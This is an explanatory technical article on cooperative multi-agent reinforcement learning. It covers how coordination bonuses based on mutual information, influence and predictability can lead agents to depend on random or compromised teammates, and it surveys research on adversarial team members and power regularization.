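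Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely, so a completely random teammate makes the largest possible bonus available. With a stuck teammate there is no bonus to earn, so the agent's best policy is to follow its sensor, however heavily the bonus is weighted. Both teammates are right about where the ball is only half the time, so neither is a useful guide, but the agent can earn a bonus by copying the random one.

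By the data processing theorem, also in *Convexity and related notions*, an answer based only on the teammate's answer cannot contain more information about the ball than the teammate's answer did. An agent that copies a coin toss therefore earns the maximum bonus for an answer that contains no information about the task.

Unlike a random teammate, one that is always wrong would let the agent be right every time by giving the opposite answer, and the agent would also earn the full bit. So accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a teammate is worth depending on. A teammate is useful if its behaviour reveals something about the task that the agent does not already know, and the mutual information between their actions does not measure that.

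### The same teammate under other objectives

The example assumes that the agent can see its teammate's answer, or something that gives it away, before acting. Konan and colleagues' method is similar, since neighbouring agents exchange provisional actions first. In Kim and colleagues' method, the agents do not see one another's choices, and their actions become dependent through a common random signal. A random teammate ignores that signal, so the agent cannot copy it, and the mutual information between their actions is zero whatever the agent does.

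Even so, the agent's objective does not go back to the task alone. Kim and colleagues reward each agent for varying its actions and for the predictability of the pair. With two agents whose actions are independent, and a predictor that has learned this, their formula reduces to a bonus of

(β/2) · (H_i − H_j),

where H_i is the entropy of the agent's own actions and H_j that of its teammate's. The agent cannot change H_j, but it can raise H_i by acting more randomly. In the ball example, with β = 0.4 and entropy in bits, the best policy would go against its sensor in about 6% of cases, and accuracy would fall from 0.90 to 0.85. Entropy is concave, so this loss grows gradually with the weight and there is no sudden jump.

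An influence reward avoids the problem in principle. The agent earns it for changing its teammate's behaviour, but a teammate that tosses a coin behaves the same way whatever the agent does. The teammate's conditional and marginal policies are therefore identical, so the influence reward is zero and only the task reward remains. If designers also rewarded the follower for being influenced, a follower with a random influencer would have the same problem as in the original example.

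Errors in estimating influence can also create a false reward. Suppose an agent has risen ten times and sunk ten times, and its random neighbour happened to rise seven times after the agent rose and four times after it sank. A model fitted to these frequencies would estimate the agent's influence at about 0.07 bits, when the true figure is zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so these errors do not cancel out over time and shrink only as the model improves.

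Roy and colleagues' TeamReg, a predictability term, penalises an agent for the squared error in its predictions of its teammates' actions. If "left" counts as 0 and "right" as 1, the best prediction for a teammate who tosses a coin is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 every time. Learning cannot remove this penalty, but the penalty is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it does not make copying more attractive. Any harm is indirect. The predictions are extra outputs of the policy network, so prediction errors that training cannot reduce keep disturbing parameters that the policy also needs.

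The penalty depends on how the prediction error is measured. For games with a fixed list of actions, Roy and colleagues compare the predicted probabilities with the teammate's actual probabilities, not with the action it took. If the teammate chooses between two actions by coin toss, a 50–50 prediction has no error, so there is no penalty.

The other half of TeamReg rewards an agent for being predictable to its teammates, which assumes that they are learning to predict it. If an untrainable piston always predicted that its neighbour would stay still, the neighbour could reduce the prediction error only by moving less. Suppose the neighbour's best move for the task is 3 pixels, the task penalty is the squared distance from that move, and the prediction penalty is the squared prediction error. With λ₂ = 1, the total penalty would be lowest if the neighbour moved only 1.5 pixels.

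In theory, CoachReg has a similar weakness. The coach loses reward when its choice of sub-policy differs from the agents' own. If one agent selects among four sub-policies uniformly at random, its share of this penalty is 2 bits minus the entropy of the coach's choice. That share is zero only if the coach also chooses uniformly at random, so it pushes the coach towards doing so. Roy and colleagues did not test this case.

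The table applies three of the objectives to the ball example. None of the four teammates reacts to what the agent does.

| Objective | Stuck teammate | Coin toss | Right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, with the teammate's answer visible | Nothing to earn | Copying earns 1 bit and costs 0.40 in accuracy | Copying earns an extra 0.83 bits and costs 0.10 | Copying earns an extra 0.58 bits and adds 0.05 |
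| Influence on the teammate | Nothing to earn | Nothing to earn | Nothing to earn | Nothing to earn |
| Squared error in predicting the teammate | Falls to 0 | Stays at 0.25 | Falls to 0.19 | Falls to 0.12 |

The influence reward never favours a bad teammate in this table, but it gives no reason to depend on a good one either.

### Noise in everyone's reward

A random teammate can also do harm without any coordination bonus. When a team has a single shared reward, every agent learns from a number that depends partly on what the others happened to do. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of agent i's estimated gradient ĝ_i approximately as

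Var(ĝ_i) ≈ σ²_self + (N − 1) · σ²_others.

The first term comes from the agent's own experimenting and the second from the randomness of the other N − 1 agents. In a large team, the second term dominates.

In the ball example, suppose the team earns one point for each correct answer. If the agent follows its sensor, its point has a variance of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). A random teammate's point has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a value that is either 0 or 1. The total is 0.34, so the agent needs almost four times as many trials to judge its own policy as precisely as it could with an individual reward. With a teammate that is right 80% of the time, it needs about 2.8 times as many. A stuck teammate adds no noise once the critic knows where the ball is, because its point is then predictable. Healthy teammates often become more consistent as they learn, which reduces the noise they add,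 but the noise from a random teammate that can't be trained never falls.

In the example, this noise slows learning but does not change which policy is best. In games such as the Stag Hunt, however, a partner's randomness also affects whether cooperation is worth trying. The mutual information bonus does change the best policy, so more training data would not solve the problem and might make copying more certain.

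Noise can remain even when the critic takes everyone's actions as input. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) compares gradient estimates from such a critic with those from a critic that takes only the agent's own action. It traces the difference in variance to how much the estimated value changes with the teammates' actions when the agent's own action is fixed. Variance is not the only measure of difficulty. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced MADDPG, analyses a simple team task with two actions per agent, which it describes as somewhat artificial. As the team grows, the probability that a single sample moves the policy in the right direction falls exponentially, even though the variance of the gradient also falls.

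Coordination is partly a response to this problem. Jaques and colleagues argued that making agents' actions depend on one another can reduce the variance of their gradients, because knowing what another agent has done reduces uncertainty. This also holds for a random teammate, but it is a reason to observe the teammate, not to copy it. A critic given the ball's location and the teammate's answer can work out the teammate's point and subtract it from the reward, which leaves only the agent's own variance of 0.09. The teammate's answer therefore helps the agent learn, even though it doesn't help the agent decide what to say.

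Yang and Liu's own remedy adds a training signal that does not reward dependence. Many engineered systems have a mathematical model of efficient operation, such as an even distribution of work across servers. Their method calculates whether each agent's action moves the system towards or away from this reference state, and adjusts the agent's advantage accordingly. They prove that this guidance does not change the stationary points (where the gradient is zero and learning can settle) of the team's objective, provided that moving towards the reference state improves performance and the policies are flexible enough. In their tests on cloud scheduling and power dispatch, teams of up to 1,500 agents converged within 10 episodes on average. The method needs a trustworthy model of the system, which a game such as Pistonball may not have.

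### Longer games and larger teams

The ball example has only one decision. In a longer game, the agent can collect the bonus at every step but may succeed at the task only once. Suppose a game has 100 steps and one point for success at the end, and that copying throughout lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5. Copying can earn up to 100 bits, so a bonus weight above 0.004 is enough for constant copying to score higher than never copying. A longer game also gives the agent more chances to notice that its teammate's behaviour is unrelated to the task, but the bonus does not reward it for acting on that.

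Learned critics add their own errors and can obscure the conflict between the bonus and the task. Kim and colleagues' critics estimate the combined value of the task reward and the coordination terms. If a critic did the same in the ball example at b = 0.5, it would estimate the value of copying at 1.0 and of following the sensor at 0.9, even though copying is 0.4 worse at the task.

Adding teammates can reduce the problem. An answer with two options has at most one bit of entropy, so the agent cannot fully copy two independent teammates at once. If one answers by coin toss and the other is right 80% of the time, copying the first scores 0.5 + b and copying the second scores 0.8 + b, so the random teammate is never the best one to copy.

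That protection fails if the random teammate is the only one the agent can observe. In a chain where each agent sees only the answer of the one before it, the first agent copies the random teammate once b exceeds 0.4. Its answers are then just as random, so the next agent faces the same choice and copies them. Every agent in the chain earns the full bonus but is right only half the time.

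## What did the fraudulent-teammate experiment test, and what did it show?

Konan and colleagues tested their method, in which neighbouring agents exchange provisional actions before they move, in a row of pistons whose middle member moved at random. They compared a version that learns only from good outcomes with one that also learns from bad ones. The two did almost equally well when every piston worked. With the random piston in the row, the version that also learned from bad outcomes held up best, while the other version and the influence method with a model of other agents (MOA) deteriorated. The evidence for why the type of feedback mattered is much weaker than the evidence that it did.

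### From a first guess to a final move

The method is called Informational Policy Gradient, or InfoPG. It borrows from cognitive hierarchy theory, an account of how people reason about one another in games. A level-0 player ignores what others might do, a level-1 player responds to what level-0 players would do, and so on. In InfoPG, agents exchange actual guesses with their neighbours. For a piston, one step of the game goes as follows:

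1. It makes a first guess at its action, a_i^(0), from its own image alone.
2. It sends this guess to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It revises its guess in light of its own previous guess and its neighbours'.
4. It repeats the exchange until there have been k rounds, then carries out the final version.

Suppose the ball is above a piston's left-hand neighbour, and both pistons first guess that they should rise, which would leave no slope between them. After one exchange, the neighbour can switch to sinking while the piston still rises, so the ball rolls left. In a second exchange, each piston receives guesses that its neighbours have already revised in response to their own neighbours, so information travels two places along the row. In a row of five, the middle piston can therefore affect all the others.

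The policy of agent i is now a rule for choosing a final action given everything it has received:

π_i( a_i^(k) | a_i^(k−1), a_j^(k−1), …, a_i^(0), a_j^(0), o_i ),

where j is a neighbour and o_i is the agent's own observation. Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction

∇J = E[ G_i · Σ_j ∇ log π_i( a_i^(k) | a_i^(k−1), a_j^(k−1), …, o_i ) ].

The sum has one term for each neighbour, and G_i is a single number that rates how well things went for agent i.

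Unlike the objectives of Jaques and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, this formula has no separate coordination bonus or bonus weight. Konan and colleagues argue that training a policy of this form still raises the mutual information between neighbours. So if InfoPG makes an agent depend on a random neighbour, the cause must be the way G_i treats good and bad outcomes, not an explicit bonus for doing so.

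### Learning from good outcomes only

The two versions of the method differ in G_i. The theory behind basic InfoPG requires feedback that is never negative. The training algorithm achieves this by taking the advantage and replacing every negative value with zero:

G_i = max(0, A_i).

The other version, Adv. InfoPG, uses the advantage unchanged. Both versions make a move more likely after a positive advantage. After a negative advantage, Adv. InfoPG makes the move less likely, while InfoPG makes no update. InfoPG can still make a bad move less likely indirectly, by making other moves more likely.

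In an ordinary game of Pistonball, where all the pistons worked, discarding the bad outcomes made little difference. InfoPG scored 7.47, Adv. InfoPG 7.33 and MOA 4.10. Neither version of InfoPG was consistently better across games when every teammate worked. In three other games summarised in Konan and colleagues' conference slides, Adv. InfoPG did best in a cooperative version of Pong, and InfoPG with a single round of exchange did best in a StarCraft battle with three soldiers on each side. Both versions were among the winners in the third, a task where walking robots carry a load together.

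A random neighbour changes this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a piston can rely on its own image, which moves the ball 1 pixel to the left every time. Or it can follow its random neighbour's guess, which moves the ball 5 pixels left half the time and 5 pixels right the other half. If each pixel to the left is worth 1 point, its own image earns 1 point on average and the neighbour's guess earns nothing. A piston that does each half the time has an average result of 0.5, which gives these advantages:

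| What the piston relies on | Advantage | Average feedback in Adv. InfoPG | Average feedback in InfoPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own image | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Its random neighbour's guess | +4.5 or −5.5 | −0.5 | +2.25 |

Learning favours whichever choice has the higher average feedback. Adv. InfoPG therefore moves the piston towards relying on its own image. InfoPG moves it towards relying on the random neighbour, because it counts lucky outcomes in full and unlucky ones as zero.

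InfoPG would draw the piston away from the better policy of relying on its own image even if the piston had already learned it. A piston that nearly always uses its own image has an average result of about 1, so using the image again gives feedback of about zero. Occasionally relying on the neighbour instead gives +4 or −6, which averages +2 because InfoPG counts the −6 as zero.

Discarding bad outcomes can reverse what an agent learns or only slow it down, depending on how much the rewards vary. It only slows learning in the earlier example, where an agent says which side a ball is on and is either right or wrong. If the agent copies a coin-tossing teammate half the time and follows its sensor the other half, its accuracy is 0.7. InfoPG's average feedback is then 0.15 for copying and 0.27 for following the sensor. The agent still learns to use its sensor, but more slowly, because the difference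 between the two is 0.12, compared with 0.40 in Adv. InfoPG.

### A random piston in the middle of the row

Konan and colleagues ran the main test on their five-piston version of the game. The middle piston, which they called fraudulent, acted at random throughout training and never learned.

A faulty piston in the middle is hard for the team to handle. The random piston is next to two of the four healthy ones, and a ball that starts on the right has to cross it to reach the left wall. If pistons exchange guesses only with their neighbors, those on one side can learn the plans of those on the other only through the random piston.

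MOA and InfoPG both deteriorated. Adv. InfoPG deteriorated least and earned the largest cumulative reward, overtaking InfoPG, which had a small lead in the ordinary game. Konan and colleagues present the comparison as a graph, which supports this ranking but doesn't show exactly how much each method lost.

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of InfoPG. They exchanged guesses in the same way, faced the same random piston, and differed only in whether they counted negative advantages. The difference in their results is therefore good evidence that discarding bad outcomes is harmful in this setting.

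MOA's decline is harder to interpret. An influence reward should be zero for a random neighbour, so MOA might have declined because it estimated influence wrongly, or simply because nobody could control one of the pistons. It also started from a much lower score. Any method would probably have lost some performance. A team that exchanges no guesses, trained alongside the same random piston, would show how much of each decline came from depending on that piston.

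The experiment covers one game and one faulty agent. That agent was present from the start of training and behaved the same way throughout, so the experiment did not test deception. An attacker that cooperated during training and did harm only afterwards would produce good outcomes while its teammates were learning, and Adv. InfoPG would strengthen their dependence on it.

Konan and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR 2022, a large machine learning conference. A brief search found no independent replication of the test as of October 2026. Research on k-level reasoning has continued with *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies it to learning itself. Each agent adjusts its policy update to the updates its teammates are about to make, then to their adjusted updates, and so on, using only the data already collected. A teammate with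 a fixed policy makes no updates, so the others have no updates to anticipate from it, and this kind of reasoning gives them no direct way to tell whether that teammate is any good.

### Do the bounds prove that mutual information rises?

Konan and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions in terms of mutual information, which they say is hard to estimate in practice. They derive a lower and an upper bound on it instead:

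p log p ≤ I(π_i; π_j) ≤ 2 log|A| + 2 log p.

Here |A| is the number of available actions, and p is the probability of an action given what the agent has observed and received from its neighbour. The upper bound makes sense only if p refers to the agent's most likely action. With four actions, for example, an action with a probability of 0.1 would give an upper bound of −2.6 bits, but mutual information is never negative.

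The argument is that a positive advantage increases p and raises both bounds, while a negative advantage lowers them. InfoPG has no negative feedback, so it should always raise mutual information. Adv. InfoPG should raise or lower it depending on how well the agents are working together.

The table gives both bounds for an agent with four possible actions. Mutual information cannot exceed log₂ 4, or 2 bits, in this case.

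| Probability of the most likely action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.50 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.37 | −0.53 bits | 1.13 bits |
| 0.50 | −0.50 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 0.70 | −0.36 bits | 2.97 bits |
| 1.00 | 0 bits | 4.00 bits |

The lower bound is never above zero, and mutual information cannot be negative, so the bound rules nothing out. When the bound rises from −0.50 to −0.36, mutual information could go up, go down or stay at zero. As p increases, the bound falls until p reaches 1/e, or about 0.37, and rises only after that.

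The upper bound is valid but mostly too high to be useful. It is lower than the 2 bits that are possible anyway only when p is below 0.5. In general, it improves on the obvious limit of log|A| when

2 log|A| + 2 log p < log|A|, which means p < 1/√|A|.

For a piston that can rise, sink or stay still, this threshold is about 0.58. An agent that has learned its task well will often prefer one action more strongly than that, and the bound then gives no information about how much the agent depends on its neighbour.

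A tighter upper bound is available. Once the neighbour's guess is known, the uncertainty left about the agent's action is at least −log p, if p is the highest probability that the agent gives any action after any guess. It follows that

I ≤ log|A| + log p,

which is half the published upper bound. With four actions and p = 0.7, it gives 1.49 bits instead of 2.97. But this is still only an upper limit, and raising a limit does not raise the quantity below it.

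As a counterexample, suppose a neighbour is equally likely to guess any of four actions, and an agent matches the guess with probability 0.7 and takes each of the other three actions with probability 0.1. The mutual information between the guess and the action is 0.64 bits. If the agent then learns to take the same action every time, p rises from 0.7 to 1 and both published bounds go up, but the mutual information falls to zero. If it instead learns to match its neighbour every time, p also rises to 1 and the bounds take the same values as before, but the mutual information rises to its maximum of 2 bits.

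The better evidence that InfoPG raises mutual information is experimental. Konan and colleagues report that mutual information was higher with InfoPG than with MOA in all four games, and that with Adv. InfoPG it increased during training, with some fluctuations. These results support their description of what usually happens in healthy teams, but do not establish that every positive update strengthens a tie between agents or that every negative one weakens it.

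### One advantage for every neighbour

Konan and colleagues attribute the success of Adv. InfoPG to agents learning not to maximise mutual information with the faulty piston. The update formula allows this, but it cannot single out a bad neighbour in one step.

Take the piston to the right of the random one, with a healthy neighbour on its other side. Its update is

A · (g_random + g_healthy),

where each g is the change in parameters that would make its chosen action more likely after that neighbour's guess. Suppose both neighbours guess that they will rise, so the piston makes a move that suits both. The random piston then sinks, the ball rolls the wrong way and the advantage is −2. The update is −2 · g_random − 2 · g_healthy. The piston becomes less likely to respond in that way to either neighbour, even though the healthy one did exactly what it had indicated. When the random piston happens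 to make a helpful move, a positive advantage strengthens both ties together.

The piston can tell its neighbours apart only by comparing many such occasions, and it learns most when the two guesses call for different moves. Following the healthy neighbour then gives a better result on average, so updates toward following it gradually outweigh the others. If updates push the piston away from the random neighbour by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the average reaches twice its standard error after about 400 independent updates. The comparison would probably take longer with a single reward for the whole team.

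Basic InfoPG makes no update after the same bad outcome. Lucky outcomes still strengthen both ties, so the piston loses half of the evidence it needs to tell a good neighbour from a bad one.

Konan and colleagues provide some direct evidence that pistons learn to ignore the random one, in sample action probabilities for the piston next to it. However, these examples are illustrative and do not include the mutual information between each pair of neighbours. A fuller test would track a healthy piston's mutual information with its random neighbour and with its healthy one throughout training, under all three methods. If the explanation is right, Adv. InfoPG should lower the mutual information with the random neighbour and maintain it with the healthy one.

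A simpler explanation would also fit the results. Without the negative advantages, following the policy gradient no longer reliably raises the expected reward and can favour gambles, as in the example of the 5-pixel swings. Adv. InfoPG might therefore have done better because it learned from unbiased feedback, and its lower dependence on the random piston might be one of several consequences. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the exchange of guesses and comparing training with and without negative advantages. If discarding them did as much damage without the exchange, dependence on the neighbour's guesses could not be the main cause.

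### Good and bad coordination in PMIC

Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration (PMIC), one of the methods in Yu and colleagues' StarCraft comparison, also adjusts mutual information to the team's results. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, were concerned with teams that settle on a mediocre plan, and their main experiments had no faulty members. They illustrated the problem with a game called *Wildlife Rescue*, in which two agents choose among three animals. The team's reward depends on both choices:

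| | Second agent rescues A | Second agent rescues B | Second agent rescues C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent rescues A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First agent rescues B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First agent rescues C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best plan is for both to rescue A, but it is risky while the agents are still learning. If the second agent chooses at random, the first earns −6.3 on average by going to A, −5.7 by going to B and 3.7 by going to C. Agents whose partners are unpredictable at first therefore have good reason to learn to rescue C. Once both have learned this, either would earn less by switching to A alone.

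Mutual information between the agents' actions does not help them escape an inferior plan. A pair that always rescues A shares 0 bits because its actions never vary. A pair whose agents always go to the same animal as each other, but choose each of the three equally often, shares 1.58 bits and earns only 7.7 on average instead of 11. Li and colleagues found that Kim and colleagues' algorithm and another method, which rewards dependence on a common signal, were both more likely than PMIC to settle on an inferior plan. Rescuing B or C could score even higher than rescuing A on those methods' own measures of coordination.

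PMIC sorts complete games into two collections according to the team's total reward. A game enters the good collection if its reward is above both the average of recent games and the lowest reward already in that collection. All other games go into the bad collection, which keeps the most recent ones. If the recent average is 8 and the lowest reward in the good collection is 9, a game with a reward of 10 counts as good, while one with 8.5 counts as bad even though it is above average. The standard for good games rises as the team improves.

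Two neural networks then estimate mutual information, one trained on each collection. At every step the team's reward goes up by

α · I_good(s; u) − β · I_bad(s; u),

where s is the state of the game, u is the list of all the agents' actions, and α and β are weights. The first term draws the team towards the patterns in its good games and the second pushes it away from those in its bad ones.

Li and colleagues tested the two halves separately. When they trained the first network only on games in which both agents rescued A, it quickly led new agents to that plan, and training it only on games in which both rescued C led the agents to rescue C. In another test, agents were stuck on an inferior plan, and their rewards gradually rose after the researchers began to penalise the mutual information associated with it. Discouraging an established form of coordination can therefore help a team even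 when every member works properly.

PMIC also differs from InfoPG and the earlier bonuses by measuring I(s; u), the mutual information between the state and the whole team's actions, instead of the mutual information between one agent's action and another's. In the example with the ball on the left or right, the team's answers share 0.53 bits with the ball's location if the agent follows its sensor. If the agent instead copies its coin-tossing teammate, both answers are independent of the ball, so the measure is zero and copying would earn no bonus, unlike in the original example.

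This protection is incomplete in a game such as Pistonball, where the state includes the position of every piston. A healthy piston that follows a random one is responding to part of the state, so its behaviour can still increase I(s; u). PMIC also scores a whole game by a single total. If a team with a random member gets lucky, the game goes into the good collection, including everything the healthy agents did. Adv. InfoPG at least gives each agent its own feedback at each step, but neither method assigns a separate score to each teammate.

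Li and colleagues found that PMIC outperformed competing methods in particle games, simulated robots and StarCraft. In a hunting game with 24 predators, the predators learned to work together only with PMIC or with Kim and colleagues' algorithm, which took three times as long. But PMIC's performance depended heavily on α and β, and it dropped when either was too large or too small. This may help explain why PMIC did poorly in most of Yu and colleagues' StarCraft scenarios. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not proved that PMIC converges or finds the best plan.

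PMIC and Adv. InfoPG need good and bad outcomes during training to determine when agents should depend on one another. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, instead penalise mutual information throughout training to prepare a team for teammates that may later become unpredictable or harmful.

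## Can a team trained only on its task still depend too much on one member?

Agents can come to depend on one another without being rewarded for it. While every teammate works properly during training, agents lose no reward by relying on one of them and have no incentive to prepare for its failure. Several groups of researchers have trained teams on the task reward alone and then taken over one member. The teams often performed far worse, although some of that drop would be expected from losing any member.

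### The cost of one compromised member

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) used a StarCraft battle between two teams of five soldiers in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one team with QMIX, an algorithm in which each agent has a network that estimates the value of every action available to it. During training, another network combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into an estimate of the team's total reward. QMIX assumes that every agent chooses its best action, so the estimate is inaccurate when one of them misbehaves.

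After training, Lin and colleagues took control of one soldier and left the other four with their trained policies. They played 500 games with each type of behaviour.

| How the fifth soldier acts | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Takes the action that its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Follows a policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

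Random behaviour alone lowered the team's performance by 8.9 points, and the most harmful policy lowered it by only 1.7 more. The trained saboteur usually hid until its team was almost beaten, then walked towards the enemy to be killed.

In another experiment, the soldier kept its trained policy, but the attacker altered the soldier's observations. The team's reward fell to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% (the figure in the paper's abstract) to zero. A teammate misled by an attacker can therefore do about as much harm as a hostile one.

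These figures do not show how much the other four soldiers depended on the fifth. A team fighting four against five would probably lose more often anyway, and Lin and colleagues did not report games in which the fifth soldier was absent.

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a better indication of dependence. They took over one member of a trained team in three games, for between a quarter and all of the steps. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In physical deception, one of two landmarks is the target, and two agents try to reach it without revealing to an opponent which one it is. The third game is a StarCraft battle with three soldiers on each side. The table shows the results when the compromised agent acted at random.

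| Share of steps under the attacker's control | Landmarks covered, out of 3 | Distance from the target in physical deception | StarCraft games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.61 | 0.16 | 95.5% |
| 25% | 1.31 | 0.23 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.33 | 6.5% |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0% |

In StarCraft, an attacker that chose when to attack did more damage, lowering the win rate from 95.5% to 18% while controlling a quarter of the steps. Across the three games, Liu and colleagues report that their attacks reduced the team's reward by between 33% and 89.6%. These percentages depend on how each game counts rewards. In cooperative navigation, the attack that cut the reward by 33% also cut the number of landmarks covered by 65%.

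Judging by the landmark figures, the healthy agents seem to have got worse too. If all three agents had contributed equally and two had carried on as before, the team would still have covered about 1.07 landmarks, but it covered only 0.50. The compromised agent may have got in the others' way, but replays also show a teammate reacting badly to it. In one game, the compromised agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached another. The teammate then stopped between the two empty landmarks and stayed there until the end.

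In physical deception, a healthy agent stayed at the target when its compromised partner abandoned the decoy landmark. Staying there could reveal the target's location to the opponent. Liu and colleagues argue that a robust agent should not have to rely on a teammate that has stopped doing its job.

### Does better teamwork protect a team?

In a 2025 study of robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids, Li and colleagues compared teams trained with different algorithms and settings. All learned to maximise the task reward in a fault-free simulation. Teams that did better at the task also tended to cope better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances grew more severe. The same was true of recovery, which the researchers measured by ending the disturbance and letting the team continue from wherever it was. A high score in training is therefore weak evidence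 that a team will survive a serious failure.

The kinds of faults a team handled well also depended on the training algorithm. Teams trained with MADDPG coped better with faulty actions, while those trained with MAPPO or HAPPO, two related policy gradient methods, coped better with faulty observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training. That noise may also help by giving each agent practice with slightly erratic teammates.

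Ordinary training choices can make a team more fragile. Having all the agents share one network often lowered task performance, robustness and recovery, especially when the agents had different roles. Choosing the best settings for each task improved robustness by an average of 34.8% and task performance by 52.6%. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same measures. But the settings also improved the robustness of ERNIE, a training method designed to withstand disturbances, by 65.8%.

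The paper's main text gives a 20% weight for the hardest single-agent test, but its appendix describes full control of the agent, so it is unclear how severe the test was.

### Leading healthy teammates astray

A hostile member can disrupt its teammates' work as well as withhold its own. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that controls one agent and learns to draw its teammates into actions that combine badly. The attacker cannot alter the teammates' observations or inspect their networks, and their policies are frozen. "Minority influence" is a term from social psychology for a small group changing the behaviour of a larger one.

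The researchers tested this on ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. They ran each attack ten times on the real robots. Under four earlier attacks, the hostile robot moved away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one healthy robot left the group to join the hostile one, and the robots ended up significantly further apart than under any earlier attack. Li and colleagues describe this as the first successful attack of its kind on real robot swarms. The result is also fairly reassuring, since most of the healthy robots still found one another in a task where no single robot is essential.

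One hostile member does more harm when a team has to fight as a unit. In a StarCraft battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the hostile soldier's movements split its own team into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The soldiers also shot at different enemies instead of concentrating their fire. Much of the harm came from what the healthy soldiers did, not just from the loss of one soldier's firepower. The attack was more effective than the earlier methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks.

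### Why mutual information is a poor measure of risk

Li and colleagues tested whether a hostile member does more harm when its actions have high mutual information with its teammates' actions. They gave the attacker a bonus for the mutual information between its own action and each teammate's next one. The attack was often weaker than with no bonus, and increasing the bonus weight weakened it further.

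Their explanation considers the two terms of mutual information, H(V) − H(V|A), separately, where A is the attacker's action and V is a healthy teammate's next action, both in a known situation. The attacker can increase mutual information by making the teammate's behaviour more varied, which raises H(V), or by making its own action a better predictor of the teammate's, which lowers H(V|A). Lowering H(V|A) is easier because the teammate's policy is frozen and the attacker's is not. The attacker therefore learns to fit in with its teammates, and the mutual information rises without any harm to the team.

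The same problem arises if designers use mutual information to look for dangerous members. Suppose one robot copies its partner but contributes nothing to the task. Their actions may share a full bit of information, yet the team would lose nothing if the copier broke down.

A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose a robot has delivered parts on time at every step since training began. Its behaviour never varies, so it shares zero bits of information with its teammates, but they all have to stop work if the parts don't arrive.

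Mutual information describes how agents behave together in normal operation. The risk depends on how much reward the others would lose if one agent behaved differently. The influence measure of Jaques and colleagues helps because it has a direction, from one agent to another, but like mutual information, it gives no weight to actions that an agent never normally takes.

### Measuring power

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure this potential loss directly. They illustrate the problem with agents that turn raw material into products through a series of steps. Each agent can do all the steps alone, or the agents can form an assembly line in which each specialises. The line is more productive, but a failure by any agent stops it. Agents trained only to maximise output will choose the line.

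Li and Dennis define the power of agent j over agent i as the most that j could reduce i's return by changing its action for one step:

power(i, j | s, π) = [ r + U_i(s′) ] − min over a_j of [ r(a_j) + U_i(s′(a_j)) ].

The first bracket is the total reward i can expect if everyone follows their policies, π, in state s. This is the immediate reward r plus the expected task reward from the next state, s′, onwards. The second bracket is the same total if j instead takes the action that is worst for i. In both cases, all agents follow their normal policies afterwards.

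For example, suppose three agents can make nine products per round together on an assembly line, or two each if they work separately. They share a reward of one point per product. If one agent stops for a round, the team loses nine points on the assembly line but only two if the agents work separately. Each agent's power over the others is therefore 9 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Power compares an agent's normal action with its worst one, so an agent can affect another's reward without having power over that agent. If every action open to j lowers i's reward by ten points, j has no power over i. Power also doesn't depend on how often j misbehaves. The robot that always delivers parts on time has a great deal of power, although it shares no information with its teammates.

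The training objective then subtracts power from the task reward:

U_i(π | s) = U_i^task(π | s) − λ Σ_t power(i, j | s_t, π).

The weight λ sets how much task reward an agent will give up to reduce its teammates' power over it. When an agent has several teammates, Li and Dennis average the power each one has over it.

### The Attack-Defense game

Li and Dennis show the trade-off in a one-move game. Two players each choose X, Y or Z at the same time, and the table gives the first player's reward. The power and the score are calculated assuming that the partner normally plays X.

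| First player's action | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z | Partner's power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3λ |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the task reward counts, both players choose X and earn 3. But a partner that switches to Z can reduce that to 0, while Y earns 2 even if the partner switches. X scores 3 − 3λ, so Y is better once λ exceeds 1/3. For example, X scores 2.25 at λ = 0.25, which is still better than Y, but only 1.5 at λ = 0.5.

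The weight λ can also be read as the probability that the partner attacks. With that probability of attack, X would earn 3(1 − λ) on average, which is the same as its score in the table. In a longer game, λ is roughly the chance of a hostile move at each step, provided that such moves are rare.

Li and Dennis use this connection to show that the objective has an equilibrium in any finite game, whatever the value of λ. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to the others' in every state. Nash's standard theorem does not apply directly, because the penalty depends on the policies as well as the actions taken.

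A larger version of the game offers several levels of protection. The last column follows from its rewards.

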